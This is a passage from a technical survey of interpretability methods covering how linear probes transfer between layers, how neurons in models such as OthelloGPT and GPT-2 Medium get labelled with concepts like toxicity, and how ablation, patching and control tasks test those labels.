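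A change of scale can have the same effect. If the two classes average 6 and 10 along the probe, with noise of 1, the best threshold is 8. In a layer where everything is twice as large, they average 12 and 20 with noise of 2, and the old threshold again gives 51.1%. Subtracting each layer's own average solves both problems without labels, provided the mix of classes stays the same. AUROC or accuracy after centring is therefore a better measure of whether a direction keeps its meaning. Raw accuracy in the new layer also depends on whether the old threshold still works, which is a much less interesting question.

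Centring doesn't correct for what later layers write along the probe direction. Accuracy falls to 73.6% if they add unrelated material with a standard deviation of 3, and to 69.1% if they remove three quarters of the difference between the classes. Such removal is a realistic worry, since Gerstner and Schütze found that neurons in later layers tend more towards removing the directions they detect.

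### Angles can mislead in both directions

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so cosine alone doesn't determine how well a probe transfers. Suppose the classes differ only in coordinate 1, by 4 standard deviations, and coordinate 2 never changes. A probe with weights (1, 10) has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true difference between the classes, but it ranks the comments in the same order as the ideal probe. Now suppose that in another layer coordinate 2 varies with a standard deviation of 20. A probe with weights (1, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.98 with the true difference but is only 69% accurate, because even a small weight on coordinate 2 adds a lot of noise.

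Measurements on real models confirm that an angle can overstate how much a probe loses when it is moved. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, then applied them at the same layer of two successors of each model. One successor was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model and the other was trained to follow instructions. The further training had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on held-out prompts from the test suite that supplied the probes' training data and at most 0.053 on an independent set. For the reasoning models, the cosine rule predicts that a probe will keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was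 in directions to which they give no weight.

Two further results from this study matter for comparisons between layers. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and most of them rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore doesn't mean that training changed this concept in particular. He also found that raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different portions of the data within one model family, because a few coordinates of the stream have very large values. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation made the cosines much steadier. Researchers who compare a probe with value vectors usually use raw coordinates, so a few coordinates may dominate their cosines too.

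A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, even though the model and layer were the same.

### A transfer matrix for preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and converted the choices into a score for each of 6,000 tasks. At each of 20 layers between layers 2 and 59, they trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. They then applied each probe to every other layer's activations on new tasks and correlated its predictions with those tasks' scores.

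A probe trained on any layer from about 26 onwards also works well on the others in that range. The probes' directions have cosines of at least 0.5 with each other throughout layers 29 to 59, and at least 0.8 between neighbouring layers. Between early and late layers, probes transfer poorly either way, and their directions are close to orthogonal.

The early layers contain information about preferences, since a new probe trained at layer 2 reaches a correlation of about 0.6, compared with a peak of 0.825 at layer 32. But a task's topic presumably predicts much of whether the model will like it, so a probe could predict preferences fairly well from a layer that represents only topics. The early and late probes may therefore detect different things that both predict the same scores. A new probe trained at layer 5 wouldn't establish which label is correct for a neuron in that layer, but the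 probe from layer 32 would be an even worse choice.

The formula for a layer-5 neuron's direct contribution to the layer-32 probe's logit still holds, whatever the probe's direction means in layer 5. But preferences are readable along other directions in layers 6 to 17, so the formula doesn't show that those layers treat the neuron's output as a preference, which a label such as "preference neuron" suggests.

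The matrix covers only one concept in one model at one position in the text. Because correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, the matrix also doesn't show whether a threshold would still work in another layer. A stable direction doesn't affect the model's choices equally in every layer. Adding the direction to the stream changed the choices mainly in layers 17 to 26, with the strongest effect in layer 23, while the probe was most accurate in layer 32. When Gilg and colleagues instead copied the activations at the end of the user's message from one prompt to another, the choice often flipped for layers 28 to 34 but hardly ever from layer 35 onwards. Neurons in layer 45 could therefore write along the preference direction too late to affect the choice.

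Gilg and colleagues also moved probes between personas, such as a helpful assistant and an "evil" character, within layer 32. The raw directions had an average cosine of 0.09, but the probes' predictions correlated with the other persona's preferences at about 0.44 on average. This is the (1, 10) example, or something close to it, in a real model. A low cosine therefore isn't enough to conclude that two layers are incompatible without testing the transfer.

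Two probes may also have a low cosine because each learned a different one of several directions that work on the training data. After the preference direction was removed from the activations, a newly trained probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but its predictions were much worse on new topics. A transfer test on the same topics would therefore not show which probe had learned a topic instead of a preference.

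### When the new layer no longer contains the concept

When a probe fails on another layer, the concept may have moved to another direction, or it may no longer be linearly decodable. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports an example of the second case from a transformer trained on Sudoku-style puzzles, with separate probes trained for every layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes for the state of rows, columns and boxes were nearly perfect. The probes for whether a digit could still go in a given cell were as good in the middle layers but much worse in layer 8, the last one. Since the layer 8 probes were trained on that layer, a probe moved there from layer 6 could hardly do better.

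The last layer is a doubtful source for other reasons too. It prepares the next prediction, and a concept that the model no longer needs may have faded by then. Tsatsos also points out that a widely used software library returns the last layer's vector after a final normalisation, but all other layers' vectors before it. A probe trained on the last layer's vector may therefore use coordinates scaled differently from those the neurons write to. Anyone who names neurons with a last-layer probe, as in the toxicity example, should check whether the probe was trained on normalised vectors.

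Probes can be trained at several points within the same layer. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 probes at eight such points in image and language models. For image models, the MLP activations after the nonlinearity gave the best probe in 64.8% of model-dataset combinations, and the residual stream in only 5.9%. For language models, a good general choice was the normalised vector that enters the MLP at about 60% of the model's depth. Odonnat and colleagues didn't move any probes, but their results give reason to doubt that a concept is equally readable from a layer's neurons and from the residual stream next to them.

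### Translating between layers

If a concept's direction changes between layers, one can try to translate it. The tuned lens is the best-known early method. Its predecessor, the logit lens, applies a model's final output step to the residual stream of a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This worked poorly in some models because their middle layers use somewhat different directions and averages from the last layer. For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a separate translation for each layer. It maps the layer's residual-stream vector h to Ah + a, where the matrix A and the constant vector a are fitted so that the translated vector leads to nearly the same prediction as the full model.

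The same algebra works for a probe. If w is a probe direction for the last layer, then

w · (Ah + a) + b = (Aᵀw) · h + constant,

so Aᵀw is the translated direction for the earlier layer, and the constant takes care of the shifted average. One could compare value vectors with Aᵀw instead of w. This would answer a different question from the direct contribution, because A also captures what later layers usually make of the earlier activations. It may also lose concepts that have little effect on the next token.

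*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors, instead of using directions in the stream. With 300 anchors, every input becomes a list of 300 angles, and the list has the same format for any model. The main version computes the angles from the concatenated activations of all layers.

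For comparison, ordinary probes were moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 residual-stream coordinates. The probes predicted either the model's answer to a trivia question or the correct answer. Their average AUROC was 48.0 with raw coordinates, about chance, and 94.0 with anchors. The raw probes were very accurate within their own model (96.6 on average across the whole set of models), so both models contained the information, but their coordinates did not correspond.

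Two MLP layers of one model are much like these two models. Their activations may be lists of equal length, but the entries don't correspond. One could try to put them in a common format by calculating the angles from the activations of each layer, or even of a single neuron group, and then applying an anchored probe from elsewhere. Bakker and Louizos didn't test this. The method would support only the decodability claim for the group, because each of the probe's weights corresponds to an anchor, not a neuron. In the residual stream, translation should matter most between early and late layers, where the raw directions differ.

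Anchors don't guarantee that a moved probe will work. A probe for whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored only 52.4 after being moved to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 78.5. A failed transfer, even after translation, is therefore poor evidence that the target lacks the concept.

### Othello, the strongest case for transfer

OthelloGPT is a small transformer with eight layers and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer. Its developers trained it to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. The model receives only lists of moves such as "D3, E3", but it tracks the state of the whole board. Researchers know the true state of every square, so they can check a label exactly.

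In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 6 (counting from 0) to classify each square as empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent. Without retraining, the probe also worked very well after layer 4, though less well after layers 3 and 7. This makes sense because the model has largely finished computing the board by layer 4 and uses the result in later layers.

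Editing the earlier layer along the direction also changed the model's moves. Nanda took the stream after layer 4 and reversed its sign only along the direction for one square. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In one case this didn't work well, but the same edit after layer 3 did. Nanda calls this the weakest part of the work, since it consists of a few examples and the size of the edit needed adjusting. In a larger experiment on 1,000 positions, described in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reduced the average number of wrong moves from 2.72 to 0.10 by adding probe directions to the stream. But they trained a separate probe for each layer, so this is better evidence for the directions themselves than for moving them between layers.

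Nanda also used the layer-6 probe to label neuron 1393 in layer 5. Comparing the probe's directions with the neuron's reading weights showed that the neuron appears to detect three conditions together: C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc, and E2 holds one of the player's own. These squares lie on a diagonal, so the three conditions make C0 a legal move. Nanda had already noticed the conditions on D1 and E2 in the neuron's activations before training the probe, which makes the agreement more convincing. A procedure that gives each neuron its single best-matching label would have labeled it something like "E2 is mine" and missed the connection to legal moves.

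This is close to the best evidence available for cross-layer names, but Othello is an easy case. The board is the only information the model needs, it fully determines the legal moves, and the model can use a large part of its 512-dimensional residual stream to represent it. Toxicity has no such central role in a language model.

### Why black and white were the wrong labels

OthelloGPT plays both sides, and it represents a disc as "mine" or "theirs" depending on whose turn it is. The original study labelled the squares as black, white or empty. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so its position along the probe direction changes sign every turn, and over a whole game a linear probe cannot separate black discs from white ones. Linear probes therefore failed on these labels, and the researchers mistakenly concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

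Nanda and colleagues trained probes on black/white labels and on mine/theirs labels. The black/white probe never exceeded 75.0% accuracy in any layer, while the mine/theirs probe reached 99.6%. About half of the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that identifies empty squares and assigns colours to the rest at random would score roughly 75%. The black/white probe had probably learned little more than which squares were empty.

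A researcher with only the black/white probe might have concluded that no neuron deals with colour. The same mistake is possible in language models. In Gemma, the preference probe of Gilg and colleagues scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than benign ones when the model acted as an assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The direction tracks what the current persona prefers, so the label "harmfulness" would fit one persona but be backwards for the other. Testing the probe on more layers would not reveal this, since the label can be wrong in all of them.

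### Later work on Othello

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that mine/theirs probes work even in an Othello model with a single layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) predicted each neuron's activation from the true state of the board with a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. Small trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The other neurons, more than half of the layer, still lack a short, accurate description of this kind, even though layer 5 is arguably the most interpretable layer of a very simple model.

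Singh and colleagues also compared the questions in the trees with the probe directions that best matched each neuron's reading weights. The trees agreed with the probe better than two simpler methods did. The probe served as the reference, so this shows only that the two kinds of description are compatible. The ablations are better evidence. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose trees contained a particular pattern that makes a move there legal. The probability of the move fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern was present and by 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. The names capture something specific, although the neurons clearly contribute to other patterns too.

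One of their examples shows why it matters which weights a researcher compares with the probe. Of the four neurons that best detect that the disc on G2 has just changed sides, two write "G2 is theirs" to the stream, and the other two do something else connected with G2. All four would get the same name from their activations, but only two would get it from their value vectors.

Singh and colleagues also checked whether the model stores the board in more than one set of directions. After layer 5, a probe for the state of a square was 99.4% accurate. When they removed its directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options. In Gemma, by contrast, new probes for preferences kept finding other directions that worked on familiar topics. Transfer is much easier to interpret when each layer has a single set of directions, because two good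 probes can't differ merely by using different sets. The check takes little enough compute to run on any probe before using it to name neurons in other layers.

The probe directions for different squares are related. In 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* showed that one can reconstruct the linear probes from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines them. If another square's vector is similar to D1's, a neuron that matches "D1 is theirs" will tend to match "theirs" on that square too, even if it uses only D1. A neuron may therefore match several labels because the probe directions overlap, rather than because it has several functions.

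## Interventions on neurons that a probe has named

If "toxicity" is the right label for a group of neurons, changing those neurons should change how toxic the model's text is. Nanda's edits to OthelloGPT changed the model's moves, but he edited directions in the residual stream, not neurons. The best-studied case with neurons is in GPT-2 Medium, where researchers used a last-layer probe to label neurons in much earlier layers.

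### Subtracting a toxic vector

Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. While the model wrote, they subtracted a vector from the residual stream in the last layer:

new stream = old stream − α · (toxic vector).

An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the results. The researchers also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and chose α so that perplexity stayed close to that of a model with safety training.

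| What they subtracted | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| The probe direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| The value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| The main direction shared by the 128 toxic vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Nothing, but after safety training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single neuron's vector achieved 60% of the reduction that safety training did. It also changed the model's top prediction after the prompt "Holy" from a swear word to "Cow".

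This is good evidence that the vector promotes toxic words, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does. Lee and colleagues subtracted the same amount of the vector at every token, whether or not neuron 770 was active there. Ablating the neuron would have removed the vector only where the neuron had added it, and the removal would have happened in layer 19, where it could still have affected later layers. They also didn't compare the result with subtracting a random vector of the same length.

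### What safety training did to the toxic neurons

The safety training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log P − β log N),

where σ is the function that turns a probe's logit into a probability. P is the new model's probability of the preferred continuation divided by the original model's, N is the same ratio for the other continuation, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred continuation and halving that of the other lowers the loss to 0.626.

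Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the toxic one while steered with the toxicity probe. The same probe was used to label the neurons and to create the training data, so the effects of training were more likely to show up along the probe direction.

DPO hardly changed the weights. Every part of the model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the activations of the toxic neurons fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that training had produced a small shift in the residual stream, spread over many layers, that keeps it away from the region where the toxic neurons activate.

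The explanation is plausible, but a fall in both toxicity and toxic activations doesn't establish that one caused the other. The activations were measured while each model wrote its own text, and a model that writes fewer insults will activate insult neurons less, whatever caused the change in its writing.

### Patching the named neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), including Lee, tested the explanation that DPO works by quieting the toxic neurons. For each of four models, they trained a last-layer toxicity probe and a DPO version, and selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with the probe. They then patched only these neurons in the original model, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation is right, this should reproduce most of DPO's effect.

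| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Most of the effect must come from outside the toxic neurons, even in the model that Lee and colleagues studied. The exact shares are less certain. In Gemma, the whole effect of the patch is a difference of 0.006 in an average score. Two earlier workshop versions of the work, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* and *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attribute 4.9% and 31.8% of the reduction, respectively, to the toxic neurons. Both figures come from projecting activation changes onto a probe instead of patching.

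The label still has some value. The 256 neurons are only 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 0.06% of those in Llama, so they have far more influence than expected for such a small group.

Yang and colleagues separately tested whether these neurons promote toxic words. They had GPT-4o check the ten tokens that each neuron's value vector promotes most, and counted the neuron as toxic if at least one of those tokens was toxic. Only 59 neurons passed in GPT-2 Medium, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. The results support the claim that some probe-named neurons promote toxic words, and neuron 770 is a clear example. But at least 253 of Gemma's 256 "toxic" neurons were given that label only because the rule always selects the top 256.

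In GPT-2 Medium, patching the 59 neurons associated with toxic words produced most of the effect of patching all 256 (19.7% against 23.9%). In Mistral, the 14 such neurons accounted for 0.63% of DPO's effect, compared with 16.5% for the full set, so nearly all of the full set's effect came from neurons that don't obviously write anything toxic.

### Groups that contain half the model

Yang and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do account for DPO's effect. Since the value vectors barely change, the amount by which training reduces what a neuron writes along the probe direction w is approximately

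reduction = (activation before − activation after) · (v · w) / |w|.

They kept all neurons with a positive reduction and sorted them into four groups by whether v points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before training was positive or negative.

| Model | Neurons in all four groups | Toxic, positive | Toxic, negative | Anti-toxic, positive | Anti-toxic, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
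| GPT-2 Medium | 57,501 | 6.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 239,460 | 25.4% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 123,898 | 28.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 238,236 | 29.7% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 29.8% |

Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2 Medium. This is much more than the 256 neurons reproduced, but the groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues also chose them by how DPO changed them, keeping the changes that lowered the probe's score and discarding those that raised it. Unsurprisingly, then, patching sometimes had a larger effect than DPO itself, and Yang and colleagues give the same explanation.

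The paper doesn't report results for a random group of neurons of the same size. If the effects of neurons added up, patching a random half of the model would reproduce about half of DPO's effect, so the baseline for the four groups should be 50%, not zero. Selecting neurons in the same way with a random direction in place of the probe would be an even more informative control. The closest available control is patching the neurons that the selection left out, which raised toxicity in all four models (from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium). The probe direction therefore does predict whether a very large set of changes raises or lowers toxicity.

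It doesn't follow that "toxic" or "anti-toxic" is a good name for a typical neuron in these groups, because almost every vector points at least slightly towards or away from any given direction. In Llama, each of the four groups holds about a quarter of the neurons, as it would if neurons were assigned to groups at random. The correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation was at most 0.004 in any model. Yang and colleagues report that toxic neurons became less active and anti-toxic ones more active, but this follows from selecting neurons with a positive reduction. The reduction is positive only if the neuron's alignment with the probe and its drop in activation have the same sign.

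Yang and colleagues extracted three perpendicular directions from the 128 most toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, corresponding roughly to curses, mild insults and sexual terms. Of all the model's value vectors, 74.7% pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from at least one other. Random signs would give 75%. The sign of a neuron's alignment with a direction is therefore close to meaningless on its own, and only an unusually strong alignment can be informative.

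The groups' effects aren't additive either. In Mistral, patching the roughly 71,000 toxic neurons with positive activations lowered toxicity by 0.005, while patching just the top 256 had lowered it by 0.052. When Yang and colleagues also patched the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations, toxicity fell by a further 0.195. A group's apparent contribution therefore depends on which groups have already been patched, and a ranking of the groups by effect would depend on the order of patching.

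Other work also suggests that DPO doesn't concentrate its changes on toxic neurons. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) developed another way to make models less toxic in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They report that, unlike DPO and the other methods they compared it with, their method makes localised edits to the neurons that encode toxicity.

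### Whether the early layers really stayed the same

The net change along the probe direction was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew towards the end of the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this upward trend may be partly due to the probe coming from the last layer, so the result does not establish that DPO leaves the early layers unchanged.

A probe direction from the last layer can miss the effect of a change in layer 5 for two reasons. Layer 5 may represent toxicity along a different direction, or the change may act indirectly by altering what later neurons do. Projecting onto the probe direction measures only a neuron's direct contribution, so it misses indirect effects. Lee and colleagues proposed an indirect effect, in which small changes in earlier layers keep later toxic neurons from activating.

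In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) looked for toxicity by comparing each layer's average activations on toxic and neutral prompts, without using a last-layer probe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference was especially large in MLP layers 1 to 5. Using a related gradient-based method, they selected layers between 0 and 6 in TinyLlama but layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Early layers can therefore respond to toxic text, but Beniwal and Singh didn't measure whether they change under DPO. Swear words in the prompts would make early layers differ in any case. Their score also adds up raw differences, so it favours layers with large activations. Neither study settles the matter. A better experiment would patch only the first ten layers with their post-DPO activations and measure the toxicity of the generated text. If toxicity fell substantially, the near-zero changes would be a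 product of the probe.

### A probe in every layer and a test for every neuron

In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used a more careful procedure to find neurons associated with political parties. They wanted to forecast elections from the internal activity of language models. They trained probes to recognise each party from its answers to voting-advice questionnaires, at each layer between 50% and 90% of the model's depth. They could then compare each value vector with a probe from its own part of the network.

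They also replaced the fixed number of neurons with a rule for outliers. In each layer, they calculated the cosine between the probe direction and every neuron's value vector. A neuron became a candidate only if its cosine was more than 2.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. If the cosines were normally distributed, the rule would select fewer than one neuron on average from a layer of 14,336, so a layer with roughly normal cosines contributes almost no candidates.

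Each candidate then had to pass an intervention. Ball and colleagues reversed the sign of what the neuron writes, so that mv became −mv, and calculated

effect = log p(party's name) − log p(party's name after the reversal).

A neuron was kept only if its median effect on held-out data was positive, meaning that it normally makes the party's name more likely. The test uses the neuron's real activations, so a neuron whose value vector points away from the party can pass if its activation is usually negative.

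To test the selected neurons, Ball and colleagues gave the model descriptions of voters followed by unrelated questions, such as which flavour of ice cream the person would order. Across 1,280 such prompts, scaling up the selected vectors made the party's name significantly more likely as the next word. Scaling up the same number of random vectors by the same amount had no significant effect.

In preliminary experiments without the sign-reversal test, the effects were inconsistent. Even with a probe from the right layer and a strict alignment threshold, the selected neurons didn't reliably have the expected effect.

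The probe's contribution is less clear. The sign-reversal test selects neurons that make a party's name more likely, and the ice-cream experiment measures whether those neurons do the same on other prompts. Neurons selected by the test alone might have worked just as well, and a comparison with random vectors can't rule this out.

Neurons can also promote a party's name without representing the party. In Qwen3-14B, the top tokens for New Zealand's Labour Party include "socialist" and "socialism", which is some evidence that those neurons represent the party. But the top tokens for both the Liberal Party of Canada and Britain's Liberal Democrats include "raries" and "RARY". These look like the endings of "libraries" and "LIBRARY", so the neurons may have more to do with the letters "Lib" than with liberal politics.

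### Selective units that a network can do without

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probe accuracy and ablation on the same groups of units in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They used 2,500 images from 50 classes for AlexNet and images from 8 classes for the other three.

For each class and layer, they measured each unit's selectivity, which is how much more active it is for that class than for other classes, and its magnitude, which is how active it is on average. They split the units into four equal sets by selectivity, then split each set into four equal groups by magnitude. The resulting 16 groups were the same size, so size couldn't explain differences between them.

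They used the retraining route, training a linear probe on each group to recognise the class. They then set the group's activations to zero and measured the deficit, which is the number of places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of possible answers. If "bookcase" fell from first to fourth, the deficit was three.

The probes worked best on the most selective groups, including those selective against the class, whose units are more active for everything else. Ablation, however, caused the largest deficits when the units were both highly selective and highly active. Removing other selective groups often had little effect. In one AlexNet layer, removing the most selective and active group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, no group in any layer caused a deficit of more than 60 places. The pattern was weaker in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101,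 where removing some less selective groups also caused deficits.

Naming groups by probe accuracy would therefore have given the name "bookcase" to several groups that the network hardly needs for recognising bookcases. This is a more relevant test of naming than most ablation studies because it concerns whole groups of equal size, although Hayne and colleagues used the class labels to form the groups.

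Two features of the design exaggerate the mismatch. First, setting a very active unit to zero is a bigger change than zeroing a nearly inactive one, so magnitude was bound to matter. Replacing activations with their averages would have been a fairer test of the information they carry. Second, Hayne and colleagues averaged the deficits over images of the target class only. Units selective against bookcases are likely to be nearly inactive on images of bookcases, in which case setting them to zero changes almost nothing. They might still keep the network from classifying other images as bookcases, but this measure wouldn't detect that.

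### What ablation and patching can miss

An ablation that has little or no effect doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Suppose that two neurons each raise the logit of a swear word by 3, and that the model needs only 2 of those 6 points to prefer it to the next-best word. Removing either neuron leaves the model's choice the same, but removing both changes it. Similarly, removing any one of the six neurons in the "an" group has little effect. Ablating whole groups helps only if the algorithm has put the interchangeable neurons in the same group, because otherwise each group will look unnecessary.

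In that example, the second neuron's activity does not change. Other neurons can also compensate by changing their activity when one is silenced. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, argue that a single round of ablation misses these backup neurons, and they search again after silencing the neurons they have already found. Recording the other neurons before and after an ablation would help distinguish compensation from redundancy.

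Ablation can also put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. Setting a neuron to zero can raise its activation. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2 Medium's neurons have a negative average activation on the toxicity prompts, including most of the 100 neurons that align best with the toxicity probe. GPT-2's activation function lets slightly negative values through, so a "toxic" neuron at −0.1 subtracts a little toxicity from the residual stream. Setting it to zero stops the subtraction and, if anything, makes the text slightly more toxic.

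Setting a neuron to its average activation isn't always safe either. A neuron that is at 10 on one token in a hundred and at 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1, a value it never takes. Holding it there removes the rare peak, which may be the only time the neuron does anything. Activations taken from a real run are values the neuron does take, but their combination with the rest of the model's activations may still be one that no input produces. For example, Yang and colleagues patched the toxic neurons with their values from after DPO while the rest of the model was still in its original state.

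It is also unclear exactly how they patched the neurons. They describe setting activations to their averages after DPO, but GPT-2 Medium's log perplexity stayed at 3.08 with more than half of its neurons patched, which is hard to believe if those neurons were frozen. They may instead have added the average change to each activation. The distinction matters because freezing a neuron has an effect even if training never changed it. Patching with the averages from before DPO would measure that effect.

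A successful intervention can also be misleading. Removing neurons needed for grammar might lower toxicity only because the model can no longer write coherent insults. Both teams therefore measured the quality of the text as well. Patching the four groups and DPO reduce toxicity by similar amounts, but they affect text quality differently. Patching lowered the F1 overlap between GPT-2 Medium's continuations and the real ones from 0.193 to 0.170, while the overlap was 0.195 after DPO.

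### Changing the concept without choosing neurons

Researchers can avoid choosing neurons by removing a concept from a layer's output and measuring how the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach in *Amnesic Probing*, using BERT. If BERT needs parts of speech to predict a missing word, for example, removing that information should make its predictions worse. They found that how well a probe could predict a property was not correlated with how much the model relied on it. Their result is an early warning against inferring that a model uses a property because a probe can decode it.

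Conclusions from removing a property depend on the removal having worked. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested whether such edits work on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must predict either "lock" or "locks". The verb must agree with "boy", so they tried to change the number of the subject (singular or plural) in BERT's activations without affecting the number of the noun "keys". They then checked the edited activations with separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target, selectivity measures how well it preserved the other property, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. All three range from 0 to 1.

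| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | Switches it | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear) | Switches it | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear) | Removes it | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear) | Removes it | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

These are the best results for each method in BERT's last layer. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the large gap between them arises because AlterRep switches the property while INLP removes it. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal has no counterpart in real language. "Boy" can become "boys", but an English noun is always either singular or plural. The checking probes were not trained on activations without a number, which may account for part of the low scores.

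Setting neurons to zero resembles removing a property, and patching in activations from another input resembles switching its value. Canby and colleagues edited whole output vectors rather than neurons, but Antverg and Belinkov saw the same contrast between shifting selected coordinates and setting them to zero. To test a label such as "toxicity", patching a group with its activations from a harmless version of the same sentence therefore seems better than setting the group to zero.

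Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, while AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. So if an edit along a probe direction has no effect in an early layer, the model may still use the concept there in a form that a linear edit can't change.

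## Statistical tests of a group's label

A researcher who compares 50 neuron groups with 40 concepts will find some good matches even if no group is related to any of the concepts. A statistical test measures how good a match chance alone would produce, and a match can be accidental in several ways. The probe may be able to learn any set of labels. The concept may be decodable from an untrained network, or from almost any group of the same size. Or the search may have covered so many pairs of groups and concepts that some were bound to match.

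### Control tasks

An early method tests the probe more than the neurons. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its assigned part of speech. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

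On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% for real parts of speech and 71.2% for random ones (the control task), a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored almost the same on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its success is little evidence that ELMo represents grammar. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognise from the first layer.

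*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that selectivity assumes the activations contain no information about the random labels. These labels depend on the word, which the activations usually identify, so high accuracy on a control task may come from information in the activations rather than from an overly flexible probe. The objection hardly matters for naming a group, since either explanation is a reason to distrust the label.

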